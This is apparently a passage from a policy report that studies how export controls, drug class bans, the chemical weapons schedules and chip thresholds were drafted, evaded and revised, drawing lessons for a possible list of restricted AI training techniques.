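The strongest evidence that the entry covered too much came from the US government. BIS, the US export control agency, published its plan for applying the entry, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015. BIS stated that the controlled items included products for penetration testing, in which a security firm attacks a client's network to find its weaknesses. The controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Because the entry set no numerical performance threshold, almost any unpublished knowledge of how to exploit a flaw could count as "required" for intrusion software.

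BIS also proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. It would by default refuse licences for any item with a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Applicants might have to hand over source code. According to Hinck, even sharing an exploit with a foreign national could have required a licence.

The proposed rules were a serious problem for companies with international security teams. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, noted that the company had paid researchers around the world more than $4 million for finding flaws. They called the rules "dangerously broad and vague" and expected Google to need thousands of licences, as iTnews reported in *Google joins chorus against infosec export controls proposal*. Symantec, FireEye and Cisco joined Google in campaigning against the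 rule, according to *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* (Lemos, 2015).

BIS received almost 300 comments. Many objected that the entries were too broad and misdescribed the items they were meant to cover, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the technology control could cripple research. BIS dropped the proposal.

Some of the trouble came from the American proposal. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, compared it with Britain's version of the same Wassenaar text. The British rules did not affect vulnerability reporting or fuzzing (finding flaws by feeding a program random input), but the American rules could be read to cover both, and EFF accused BIS of disregarding the list's general notes. Campaigners who wanted the controls also disagreed with one another. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar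 Agreements* (2015) maintained that the controls did not restrict the research, development or sale of exploits, whereas EFF thought the clarifications BIS issued in June 2015 had made matters more confusing. An inspector cannot apply an entry consistently if two governments and two specialist groups cannot agree on what it covers.

The network surveillance entry, which the members adopted at the same meeting and for the same reason, drew far fewer comments. It applies only to a product that performs every function on a stated list. This spares most ordinary products, but it also lets a seller easily avoid the entry by leaving out one function and supplying it separately. US rules partly close this gap by prohibiting the export of equipment that the exporter intends to be combined into a listed system, though enforcing that prohibition requires proving intent.

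### Eight years to a working rule

In March 2016 the US Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed. That December its negotiators could not persuade the other 40 members to accept even narrower wording. They succeeded a year later. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the main changes of December 2017:

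- The entries for equipment and software now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software, where they had referred to operating it or communicating with it.
- The technology controls no longer apply to information that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", meaning reporting flaws and dealing with attacks.
- The software entry excludes products that only provide basic updates.

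BIS took nearly four more years to publish a new rule, in October 2021. The rule created an exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover the most heavily restricted countries, and it limits sales to governments and some private buyers in a longer list of countries. Companies also cannot use the exception if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into or disrupt computers without their owners' authorisation. The rule can therefore treat the same program differently depending on whether it is for an authorised penetration test or a criminal break-in.

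BIS first planned to start the rule in January 2022 but postponed it (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception*, 2022). It took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. That was eight years and three months after the members agreed on the first text, or about seven times the chemical treaty's 420 days. The members of the European Union moved sooner, as the EU had put intrusion software on its own control list by 2015. Still, revising the shared text alone took four years and required the consent of governments that had no problem with the original.

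### Did the exemptions repair the entry?

Many critics concluded that a list cannot cover an attack method without also covering its defensive use, because attackers and defenders run the same code. Supporters of the entry reply that it was only ever meant for commercial spyware. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who had helped draft the controls told the organization they never intended to catch legitimate research tools. On this view, the 2017 text made that intention explicit.

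The critics were right about the definition. The main changes of 2017 did not alter the definition of intrusion software, and Hinck doubted that they protected legitimate tools whose purpose is neither disclosure nor incident response. The word "generation" also stayed in the software entry, so the wording still covers a program that produces exploits automatically for defensive research, unless its developers publish it and so take it outside US export rules altogether. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), who reviewed the debate, also found many ambiguities in attempts to define cyber weapons rigorously.

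The rule's defenders have a better case that it can work in practice. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the US delegation, welcomed the 2017 changes as fixes for the industry's complaints, and BIS expected its 2021 rule to have minimal impact. But the improvement came from adding conditions about purpose and customer. The same technical description of an exploit is exempt when a researcher sends it to the maker of the faulty program for repair, but may need a licence when the researcher sends it to a buyer who wants to use it.

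A list of training techniques could follow this pattern. It could ban rewards based on the chain of thought and exempt work intended to make reasoning more informative, such as the method of Anwar and colleagues. The exemption would have to state what evidence of purpose a developer must show, or any developer could claim it. Whoever enforces the list could not investigate a buyer, as an export licensing office can, because a developer's internal training run has no buyer.

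### Effect on the spyware trade

There is little evidence that the entry reduced the sale of spyware to repressive governments. Hinck reports that after the EU listed intrusion software, there were continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance toolkits to dictators in the Middle East. The EU responded by trying to rewrite its export law with more attention to human rights. The entry may still have prevented some sales. Some of the sales that went ahead may also have been legal, because a government can license a sale to a customer that human rights groups condemn.

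The entry also had limited reach. Israel is not a member of the Arrangement, although its law automatically adopts the Wassenaar controls. In early 2016 Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, and a few months later it substantially reduced its licence requirements.

Even if sales had fallen, it would have been hard to attribute the fall to the new entry. Many of the products were already under export controls because they contained encryption, as BIS acknowledged in 2015. The British government had begun to control exports by Gamma, the company behind FinFisher, before the Wassenaar members agreed on a definition of intrusion software.

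## Drug class bans and the substitutes that followed, 2008 to 2026

Drug laws provide the best measured evidence of what happens when a listed item is easy to replace. In the late 2000s, manufacturers, many of them in China, began selling new drugs that copied the effects of illegal ones but that the law's wording did not cover. Police laboratories and coroners record the drugs they find, so researchers can count how often a drug appears before and after a ban and look for its replacement.

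### Four ways to write the law

The simplest method is to list each drug by name. In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can issue a temporary order placing a new drug in Schedule I, the strictest category. DEA officials said each order for a chemical relative of fentanyl typically took more than a year, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. New relatives kept appearing in the meantime. Legislators have tried three other methods to anticipate manufacturers' new drugs.

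| Method | What the authorities must show | Does it cover a drug nobody has seen before? |
|---|---|---|
| Named entry | The substance is the listed chemical | No |
| Analogue law (US, 1986) | Its structure and effect are "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug | Perhaps; a jury decides |
| Family entry (Britain, since the 1970s) | Its structure fits the definition | Yes, if it belongs to the family |
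| Ban on effect (Britain, 2016) | It is psychoactive and not exempt | Yes, once someone proves the effect |

Family entries in drug law work like the sarin entry in the chemical weapons schedules. The DEA's temporary order against fentanyl's relatives, issued in February 2018, adapted a British definition from 1986. It covered any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless another entry already listed it. Congress made the ban permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The Act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of known members of the family, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if the list omits it. A list of AI training techniques could use the same design, with a binding definition and a published, non-exhaustive set of examples.

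Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is closer to an outcome rule. It bans the import, distribution and sale of any psychoactive substance that other drug laws don't cover, apart from exempted products. It immediately ended open sales through shops and websites. However, someone still has to prove that a substance is psychoactive. In *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026) identify two substances from British post-mortem tests that they could not count as banned under the Act because nobody had yet proved this.

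### "Substantially similar" in court

The US Analogue Act of 1986 treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is meant for human consumption and resembles a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. Its chemical structure must be substantially similar, and its actual, claimed or intended effect must be similar or stronger. The Act sets no method for measuring similarity, and official summaries of the test differ. GAO describes a test of both structure and effect, whereas the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes a test of either structure or effect.

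Prosecutors call expert witnesses to testify that the substance resembles a listed drug, and the defence can call its own to testify that it does not. Officials described the result to GAO as a "battle of the experts". Chemists can examine the substance's structure, but they have to extrapolate its effect because it would be unethical to test an unknown drug on people. Prosecutors told GAO about one substance that counted as an analogue in two trials but not in a third.

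Defendants have also argued that the Act is too vague to give fair warning of what is illegal. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado agreed with respect to one drug, partly because scientists could not agree even on a method for judging structural similarity. Most later challenges failed. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court reasoned that this requirement eased any vagueness problem.

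Some prosecutors avoid the Act when they can, for example by charging a heroin offence if the dealer also had heroin. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 federal cases involving a fentanyl analogue also involved another Schedule I drug.

A family entry removes most of this uncertainty. Once a laboratory has identified the molecule, the prosecutor does not have to prove that it resembles fentanyl or has similar effects. The DEA deliberately left effects out of its 2018 definition, because otherwise nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until it had been tested. A rule against training methods "substantially similar" to a banned one would bring back the expert dispute, and an AI inspector might have to settle it in days, without a jury.

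### Synthetic cannabinoids in British deaths

Rock and colleagues examined drugs found in people after death in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022, using voluntary reports from more than 85 percent of coroners. They compared the findings with the dates of British, Chinese and United Nations controls. British bans usually came first, but detections tended to fall only after China acted, probably because Chinese factories supplied the drugs.

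Their data let readers compare a named entry with a family entry for the same kind of drug. Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors as cannabis. In 2018 China banned one of them, 5F-ADB, by name. Detections in British deaths fell from 50 in 2018 to 5 in 2019, while detections of three close relatives rose from 4 to 49. The total for all synthetic cannabinoids fell from 87 to 63 over the same period, then rose to 89 in 2020 and 112 in 2021.

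In May 2021 China banned many structural families of synthetic cannabinoids at once. Total British detections fell from 112 to 14 in 2022. Three of those 14 were of two compounds that the Chinese definition did not cover, so substitutes had appeared within about a year and a half, but in very small numbers.

This is good evidence that the family entry worked better than the named one, although the size of the difference is uncertain. Toxicologists find only the drugs they screen for. Rock and colleagues point out that a drug that disappears from the data must have been on the screening list beforehand. But a new substitute might not be on the list yet, so the study measures the disappearance of old drugs better than the arrival of new ones. It also covers only one full year after the ban. Rock and colleagues ran no formal statistical tests, because the various controls came too close together.

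*"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that the synthetic cannabinoid 5F-ADB was still widely available nearly three years after Germany listed it. Supply dropped only after international controls took effect in late 2018, and a close relative soon replaced it. In 2016, Germany had also adopted a law covering whole families of drugs, which it widened in 2019. The law describes synthetic cannabinoids as combinations of standard parts. *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* reports that manufacturers responded by using parts the law did not describe. It also links such laws to a decline in the number of new drugs reaching Europe, but acknowledges that there could be other causes.

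The evidence on stimulants is harder to interpret. In October 2015 China banned 116 substances by name, including 30 stimulants that appear in the British deaths. Detections of those 30 fell from 96 in 2015 to 31 in 2016. Britain had already banned 22 of them, which suggests that the Chinese ban contributed more to the fall, but Britain's ban on substances defined by their psychoactive effect began in May 2016 and may also have contributed.

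Rock and colleagues suspect that users then went back to cocaine, which may be more dangerous than some of the drugs it replaced. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022. But they had already more than doubled between 2010 and 2015, before either ban, so the later rise could largely reflect an existing trend.

### Fentanyl moves to Mexico

China banned fentanyl-related substances as a class on 1 May 2019. GAO found that seizures of fentanyl and related substances from China at US ports of entry fell from 352 in fiscal year 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Most of that fall came before the ban, as monthly seizures had already dropped from 76 in December 2017 to 3 in May 2018.

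Chinese companies may have stopped early because their government warned them about the coming law. The DEA had also announced its own class ban in December 2017, and American customs officers were getting better at finding fentanyl in the mail. GAO could not separate these causes. Its data also did not distinguish fentanyl from related substances, so the data cannot isolate the effect of banning those substances.

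The replacement was a new supply route from Mexico, where criminal groups made fentanyl from ingredients imported from China and elsewhere. Seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669 over the same period, and total seizures rose from an average of 66 a month to 92. *The American fentanyl epidemic* puts the US death rate from fentanyl at 0.82 per 100,000 people in 2013 and 20.82 in 2022, with much of the increase after 2019, when Mexico became the main producer. China's ban may have achieved its narrow aim, since Chinese producers largely stopped exporting finished fentanyl to the United States, but Americans could still buy the drug.

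AI developers could likewise move a training run to a country outside an agreement, although a large data centre is harder to relocate or hide than a drug laboratory.

### Fewer new versions of fentanyl

The DEA issued its class order on fentanyl relatives in February 2018. In 2016 and 2017, American laboratories had reported 7,058 finds of relatives that the law did not yet list by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 5,852, a fall of about 17 percent. The later count includes 5,065 finds of 11 drugs that the DEA had listed by name shortly before the order. Leaving those drugs out reduces it to 787, a fall of 89 percent, which makes the order's effect look much larger.

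The number of new drugs is more convincing evidence. The DEA identified 26 new relatives of fentanyl in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it. None of the 12 became common. One relative from the earlier period had 2,149 laboratory reports in two years, more than four times the total for all 12 later ones. A family entry should have this effect, because a small change to the molecule no longer makes a drug legal. GAO still would not attribute the drop to the order, because China's ban, drug prices and police priorities could also have affected the numbers.

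GAO found only eight prosecutions that relied on the order in almost three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* shows federal trafficking cases for ordinary fentanyl rising from 895 in fiscal year 2019 to 3,639 in fiscal year 2024. Supporters can read the small number of prosecutions under the order as a sign of deterrence, but there would also be few if traffickers had switched from chemically altered versions to ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal.

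A later dispute shows how hard it is to attribute changes in overdose deaths to a particular government action. Vangelov and colleagues argued that Chinese measures had disrupted the fentanyl supply from May 2023 and so caused most of the recent fall in US overdose deaths. They supported this with a correlation of 0.37 between the purity of fentanyl powder and deaths, but purity would then account statistically for only about 14 percent of the variation in deaths (0.37 squared). *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, which re-examined the claim, notes that death rates in some states had peaked as early as 2021, before the supposed disruption.

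### From nitazenes to orphines

Nitazenes are synthetic opioids from a different chemical family, so the fentanyl order does not cover them. They reached the recreational drug market in 2019, the year after the order, according to a DEA notice in the Federal Register (2026). David Zhu, who studies the drug supply, holds that the order "created a regulatory vacuum" for them (Green, 2026, *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*). The United States went back to listing individual drugs by name, and in October 2025 the DEA added seven more nitazenes (DEA, 2025).

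China listed ten nitazenes in 2024 and banned the whole class in July 2025. American laboratory reports of nitazenes almost halved in 2025, and in Ohio they fell from 761 to 188, according to *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026). Reports of another opioid class, the orphines, rose from 17 in 2024 to 165 in 2025. China banned the orphines as a class in October 2026, 15 months after it banned the nitazenes.

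A similar but smaller shift happened earlier in Britain. China banned one nitazene by name in 2021. Detections of that drug in British deaths fell from 17 that year to 2 in 2022, while detections of three other nitazenes rose from 5 to 11.

Zhu also attributes the emergence of orphines to China's class ban on nitazenes, but the dates only partly support this. Orphines had been in the United States since 2019. Green notes that the first US overdose deaths linked to them came in July 2025, the same month as the Chinese ban. The manufacturer had presumably made those drugs before the ban, perhaps anticipating it or responding to the 2024 listings. The ban could still have helped orphines spread afterwards.

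Orphines also only partly replaced nitazenes. Ohio alone had 573 fewer nitazene reports in 2025, while orphine reports nationwide rose by only 148. Some laboratories may have missed orphines because they did not expect them. Even a small supply of a strong drug can do great harm, and one orphine, cychlorphine, is about 10 times as potent as fentanyl. By November 2026, Tennessee had recorded 71 deaths involving orphines.

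These cases suggest that listing a whole family makes substitution harder but doesn't end it. A manufacturer can get around a ban on a named drug by altering one part of the molecule, much as chip designers adjusted their products to fit export limits, but a class ban requires it to find a drug in a different class. Whether the same would hold for AI depends on how hard it is for developers to switch to a different family of training methods. Switching may be very easy where two families can produce the same weight updates, as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can.

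A broader definition would cover several classes at once. A bill from 2019 would have banned chemicals that activate the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and similar drugs work. In principle this would have included nitazenes and orphines from the start. But a laboratory would have to test what each new molecule does as well as identify its structure. The definition would also need exemptions for opioid medicines.

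### Harmless compounds and hindered research

The main objection to class bans is that a small change in structure can greatly change a drug's effect. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to heroin. In 1985 the DEA temporarily banned two relatives of fentanyl because of their structure, then had to lift the bans a year later because it found no evidence that people could abuse them. The 2018 definition excludes both. Even so, defence groups told GAO that prosecutors had charged at least three people since 2018 with Schedule I offences involving one of them.

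Nobody knows how many harmless or useful drugs the fentanyl family contains, because most of its thousands of members have never been tested. By March 2021 the US health department had analysed 15 and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. That is weak evidence about the rest, because the DEA had chosen those 15 from drugs already on the illegal market, where inactive compounds would not sell well. Of 31 relatives that the DEA had listed by name and that would otherwise fit the definition, five have accepted medical uses.

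The health department preferred a definition that included a substance's effect on the body, so that fewer harmless substances would need to be removed later. Congress had taken that approach in 2012, when it defined synthetic cannabinoids by both their structure and their activity at the cannabinoid receptor. The DEA replied that a definition by structure alone gives certainty from the first day.

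Severe penalties make mistakes more serious. A 100-gram mixture containing any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue can bring a minimum sentence of ten years. More than 100 civil rights groups had raised concerns about the class ban by the time of a U.S. House of Representatives (2021) hearing on making it permanent. *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) argued that the ban would worsen mass incarceration and racial disparities. Federal prosecutors replied that they were unlikely to charge anyone over a substance with no psychoactive effect.

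Researchers objected that the ban would make it harder to discover new treatments for pain and overdose. To study a Schedule I drug, a scientist needs permission from the state, the research institution and the DEA, after a review by the Food and Drug Administration. The DEA pointed out that it had approved all 28 scientists who applied to study the fentanyl family, but that figure leaves out anyone the paperwork deterred from applying. The 2025 Act shortened the process by letting a scientist who already holds a suitable registration begin federally funded work 30 days after notifying the government.

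Congress did not adopt the other proposed remedy, a quick way to remove harmless substances from the ban. Federal agencies had recommended giving the DEA 90 days to act once the health department finds that a substance has no potential for abuse. Under the 2025 Act, such a substance must go through the ordinary process. Plaintiffs in a marijuana case calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug had taken about nine years on average.

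## The nerve agent amendment, 2018 to 2020

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its schedules for the first time after an attack with a nerve agent that was not on them. On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. In June Dawn Sturgess, a woman in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and later died. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), the agent belonged to the Novichok group, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Britain blamed Russia for the attack. Russia denied this and has also denied ever researching such agents. The changes to the schedules took effect on 7 June 2020, 826 days after the Salisbury attack.

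### Seven months without a proposal

The first delay came before the amendment procedure began. Guatemala raised the possibility of a new entry at a meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft one. In July the Scientific Advisory Board also recommended considering new entries. But only a member state can propose a change, which the governments making these calls did not fully appreciate, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal on 16 October, 226 days after the attack. An AI agreement could avoid this kind of delay by letting its own technical staff propose entries.

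### The procedure and the real dates

*Article XV* sets deadlines for most of the steps after a state makes a proposal. The dates below come mainly from the members' two final decisions, the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

| Step | Deadline | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
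| A state submits a proposal | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days after receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days after receipt | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Any state may object | 90 days after receiving the recommendation | 9 April 2019: Russia objects | 9 April 2019: Burundi objects |
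| If a state has objected, all members decide | Their next session | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| The Director-General notifies the members | None | 10 December 2019 | 10 December 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Council's 90 days seem to run from the original proposal, not from the Director-General's evaluation, since the Council acted exactly 90 days after the joint proposal and 88 days after the Russian one. If so, the first two periods overlap, and an undisputed change takes at most about 360 days, not 420, the sum of all four periods.

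The disputed change took 600 days. Russia let the Council recommend the joint proposal by consensus but dissociated itself from the decision, then objected 85 days later. Burundi objected the same day to the rejection of Russia's proposal, as Article XV also allows. Both proposals then had to wait for the annual Conference of all member states in November. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, about eight months earlier than it did.

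A single objection can delay a change to the schedules but, unlike in the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot block it. The Conference decides on such changes as "a matter of substance", so if consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the states voting is enough. In the same week as the nerve agent decision, the members passed the OPCW's budget this way by 106 votes to 19, with Russia among those opposed. The nerve agent decision was much easier. According to *The 24th Conference of States Parties*, a series of daily reports published by the CWC Coalition (2019), no delegation asked to speak, the chair adopted both proposals with one fall of the gavel, and the delegates applauded.

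States did not have to ratify the changes, as the Director-General confirmed that day in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), but they still had to bring their national laws into line with them.

### Broad families against short lists

The two proposals covered some of the same chemicals in very different ways. The joint proposal consisted of two broad families, which Kelle estimates contain about 300 billion possible structures, excluding ring-shaped variations. The sarin entry covers 3,516 by a similar count.

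Russia's proposal had five parts. The first two described the same two families, but so narrowly that only seven structures fit. The third listed one more chemical. The fourth added two families of carbamates, an unrelated class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth was a group of 14 other chemicals.

Russia complained that the joint proposal's families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. This is plausible, since nobody can test 300 billion structures. But the breadth probably does little harm, because the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichok agents. A list of seven structures would have left out any harmless related chemicals, but also billions of others that a weapon maker could try as substitutes.

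A dispute over the fifth part of Russia's package held up the whole package. The Director-General's evaluation found that the chemicals in that part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. The Council saw no obstacle to the other four parts, but Russia had submitted all five together, so the Council rejected them all. In April 2019 Russia suggested merging its proposal with the joint proposal, but the joint proposal's sponsors insisted on separate decisions. Russia dropped the fifth part in September, which allowed both proposals to go forward.

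The OPCW's staff then combined the overlapping parts into four new entries.

| New entry in Schedule 1 | Type | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | One broad family | Joint proposal, with an example from Russia's narrower version |
| 14 | One broad family, which includes the agent reportedly used in Salisbury | Joint proposal, with examples from Russia's narrower version |
| 15 | One named chemical | Russian proposal |
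| 16 | Two carbamate families | Russian proposal |

The entries define the chemicals by structure, and none contains the word "Novichok". Publications had disagreed about which chemicals that name covered, and the structural definition avoided the need to settle the question. Drafters of a rule on a well-known training method have the same reason to describe the procedure and leave out its nickname.

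### The dilemma of disclosure

A precise entry lets companies and inspectors identify dangerous chemicals, but it gives everyone else the same information. This was one reason Western governments kept Novichok agents out of the original treaty negotiations. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, they knew about the Soviet programme by the 1990s but feared that raising it would expose their intelligence sources and help others make the agents.

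Koblentz told *Science* that people also feared a "Pandora's box", in which listing the agents would force governments to regulate their ingredients and so burden the chemical industry. The United States classified the agents as top secret for years, according to Stone in *Assassinations and Top Secret Chemicals*, a set of excerpts from that 2019 article.

Secrecy hampered the people responsible for detecting and treating poisonings. In 2011 the Scientific Advisory Board looked into reports of new nerve agents but found nothing to confirm them. After Salisbury it recommended giving the OPCW's staff and partner laboratories data for identifying the agents. The Executive Council has since added several of the new chemicals to the OPCW's reference database. Stone expected the new openness to encourage research on treatments.

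By 2018 much less about the agents was still secret. A former chemist in the Soviet programme had published structures about a decade earlier, although other publications contradicted them. The attack then showed that someone had a working agent, and Britain needed other governments to know what it was. Silence may have kept useful details from terrorists and smaller states for some years. But it hid nothing from the country that Western governments suspected of having the agents, and it meant that any work that country did on them was not routinely inspected.

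Listing a broad family of chemicals rather than specific structures can reduce the risk from disclosure as well as the supply of easy substitutes. A list of seven structures comes close to identifying the weapons, whereas a family of 300 billion does not. The examples printed with the joint proposal were also chemicals that no earlier publication had linked to Novichok agents, possibly on purpose.

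The dilemma could be worse for AI. Someone who knows a nerve agent's structure still needs the ingredients and skill to make it, but a clear description of a training method may be most of what a competent developer needs. If the parties discovered a cheap way to make models much more capable, a ban precise enough to obey might spread the method to developers outside the agreement. The parties could not keep the entry secret, because developers would need to read it to comply. A permitted list largely avoids this problem because it describes only methods that the parties consider safe.

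### Illegal but not inspected

Under the treaty's purpose test, the Salisbury attack was illegal even though the schedules did not yet list the nerve agent. The test also let Britain accuse Russia of failing to declare a weapons programme based on unlisted chemicals. Listing the chemicals gave the OPCW the right to monitor them, as Chemistry World noted when the change was announced.

OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out the new duties. From 7 June 2020, states had to report any transfer of the newly listed chemicals to another member. They had until 2 October 2020 to declare any laboratory that was already working with the chemicals and planned to continue in 2021, and an inspection would follow as soon as possible. Reports on work done in 2020 were due by 31 March 2021 and had to cover only the period after 7 June.

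A state could therefore stop its work before the starting date and never declare it under these rules. Costanzi and Koblentz give the example of Shikhany, the Russian site where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents originated. In April 2018, a month after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the site. If it finished before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site under the new entries. Russia's official reason was that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, so its motive can't be established from the timing. Similarly, if a ban on a training technique took 600 days to come into force, AI developers could complete a training run in that time and keep the model.

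In August 2020, just over two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another unlisted agent of the same group. According to Kelle, the agent combined features of one of the new families and the single named chemical. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that the entry for the named chemical did not cover its close relatives. They had recommended replacing that entry with a whole family and adding another family that both proposals had missed.

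The case shows that naming a chemical on a list gives little protection against closely related ones, even when the same list also includes broad chemical families. It is not evidence that anyone designed the agent to evade the new list, since the agent may have existed for decades.

The attack was again illegal under the purpose test, but the test did not settle who was responsible. Russia initially proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally put four questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents but did not answer the questions.

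No state appears to have formally proposed another change to the schedules by late 2026, although Costanzi and Koblentz had also called for adding more carbamate families. Kelle recommended that the members reaffirm and clarify the purpose test, because no list will ever be complete.

### Ruling out a purpose

In 2021 the members addressed a different danger without changing the schedules: the spraying of drugs that act on the brain and spinal cord and can make people lose consciousness. The Convention lets police use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether this included spraying such drugs. In 2018 Russia took the position that the Convention did not regulate this use, according to a paper published by the OPCW (2024).

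A list would have been a poor remedy. The Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2008 that drug research was producing many new compounds of this kind, so any list would soon be out of date. Many of these compounds also have legitimate uses. The board had concluded in 2003 that scientists were unlikely to find a compound of this kind safe enough to use as a "non-lethal" weapon.

Australia, Switzerland and the United States therefore proposed clarifying what the permitted purpose of law enforcement covered. On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement for the purposes of the Convention. The decision covers drugs not yet invented, does not publish a list of the most effective ones, and does not restrict their use in hospitals.

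This alternative to an amendment was slow, with the decision coming seven years after Australia introduced the term "CNS-acting chemicals" in 2014 to get the discussion moving. The proposal had 32 sponsors in March 2021, according to Russian Federation's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), and 52 in December, according to the OPCW (2021). The members still had to vote, and they approved it 85 to 10, according to Iran Watch's *Condition 10(C) Report*, a copy of a US government report on treaty compliance. The same report links the American effort to concerns that Russia and Iran were pursuing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

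Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered. He told the Russian news agency TASS that about 10,000 substances could qualify, including some used in farming and medicine. This omission would be a serious fault in a rule about owning or making chemicals, but it matters less here because the decision restricts only one use. Police who plan to spray a drug on people presumably know how it works, and so can tell whether the decision covers it.

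An AI agreement could rule out particular excuses in the same way. Its members might agree, for example, that saving computing costs does not justify training that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. But such a ruling would not give inspectors new access. The 2021 decision added no chemicals to the schedules, so it created no new declarations or routine inspections for the drugs it covers.

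## Chip and compute thresholds, 2022 to 2026

The first list entries aimed at advanced AI limit quantities that an engineer can measure or calculate, rather than training techniques. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China according to their speed. The European Union and California later passed laws that apply to models whose training exceeds a certain number of operations. These numerical limits are far easier to apply than a rule about "intrusion software", but companies have found ways around them and they go out of date quickly.

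### The chip limits of October 2022

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from volatile memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more in both directions combined.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, came to 4,800 or more.

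The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. BIS would refuse most export license applications.

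An exporter could classify a chip from a sales brochure, because the rule used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed. BIS also applied the entry to chips of any design, expressly including processors that compute with light and ones that imitate nerve cells, so a manufacturer could not avoid the entry by building equally fast hardware of a new kind.

### One chip under both rules

Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which was the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was just as fast at arithmetic but needed no licence.

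Nvidia made a substitute for its newer H100, called the H800, by slowing the chip's links in the same way. The H800 was cheap to make, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models of its time.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this condition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. BIS kept the limit of 4,800 but renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP). In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS accepted companies' complaint that the old calculation was ambiguous, partly because the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation".

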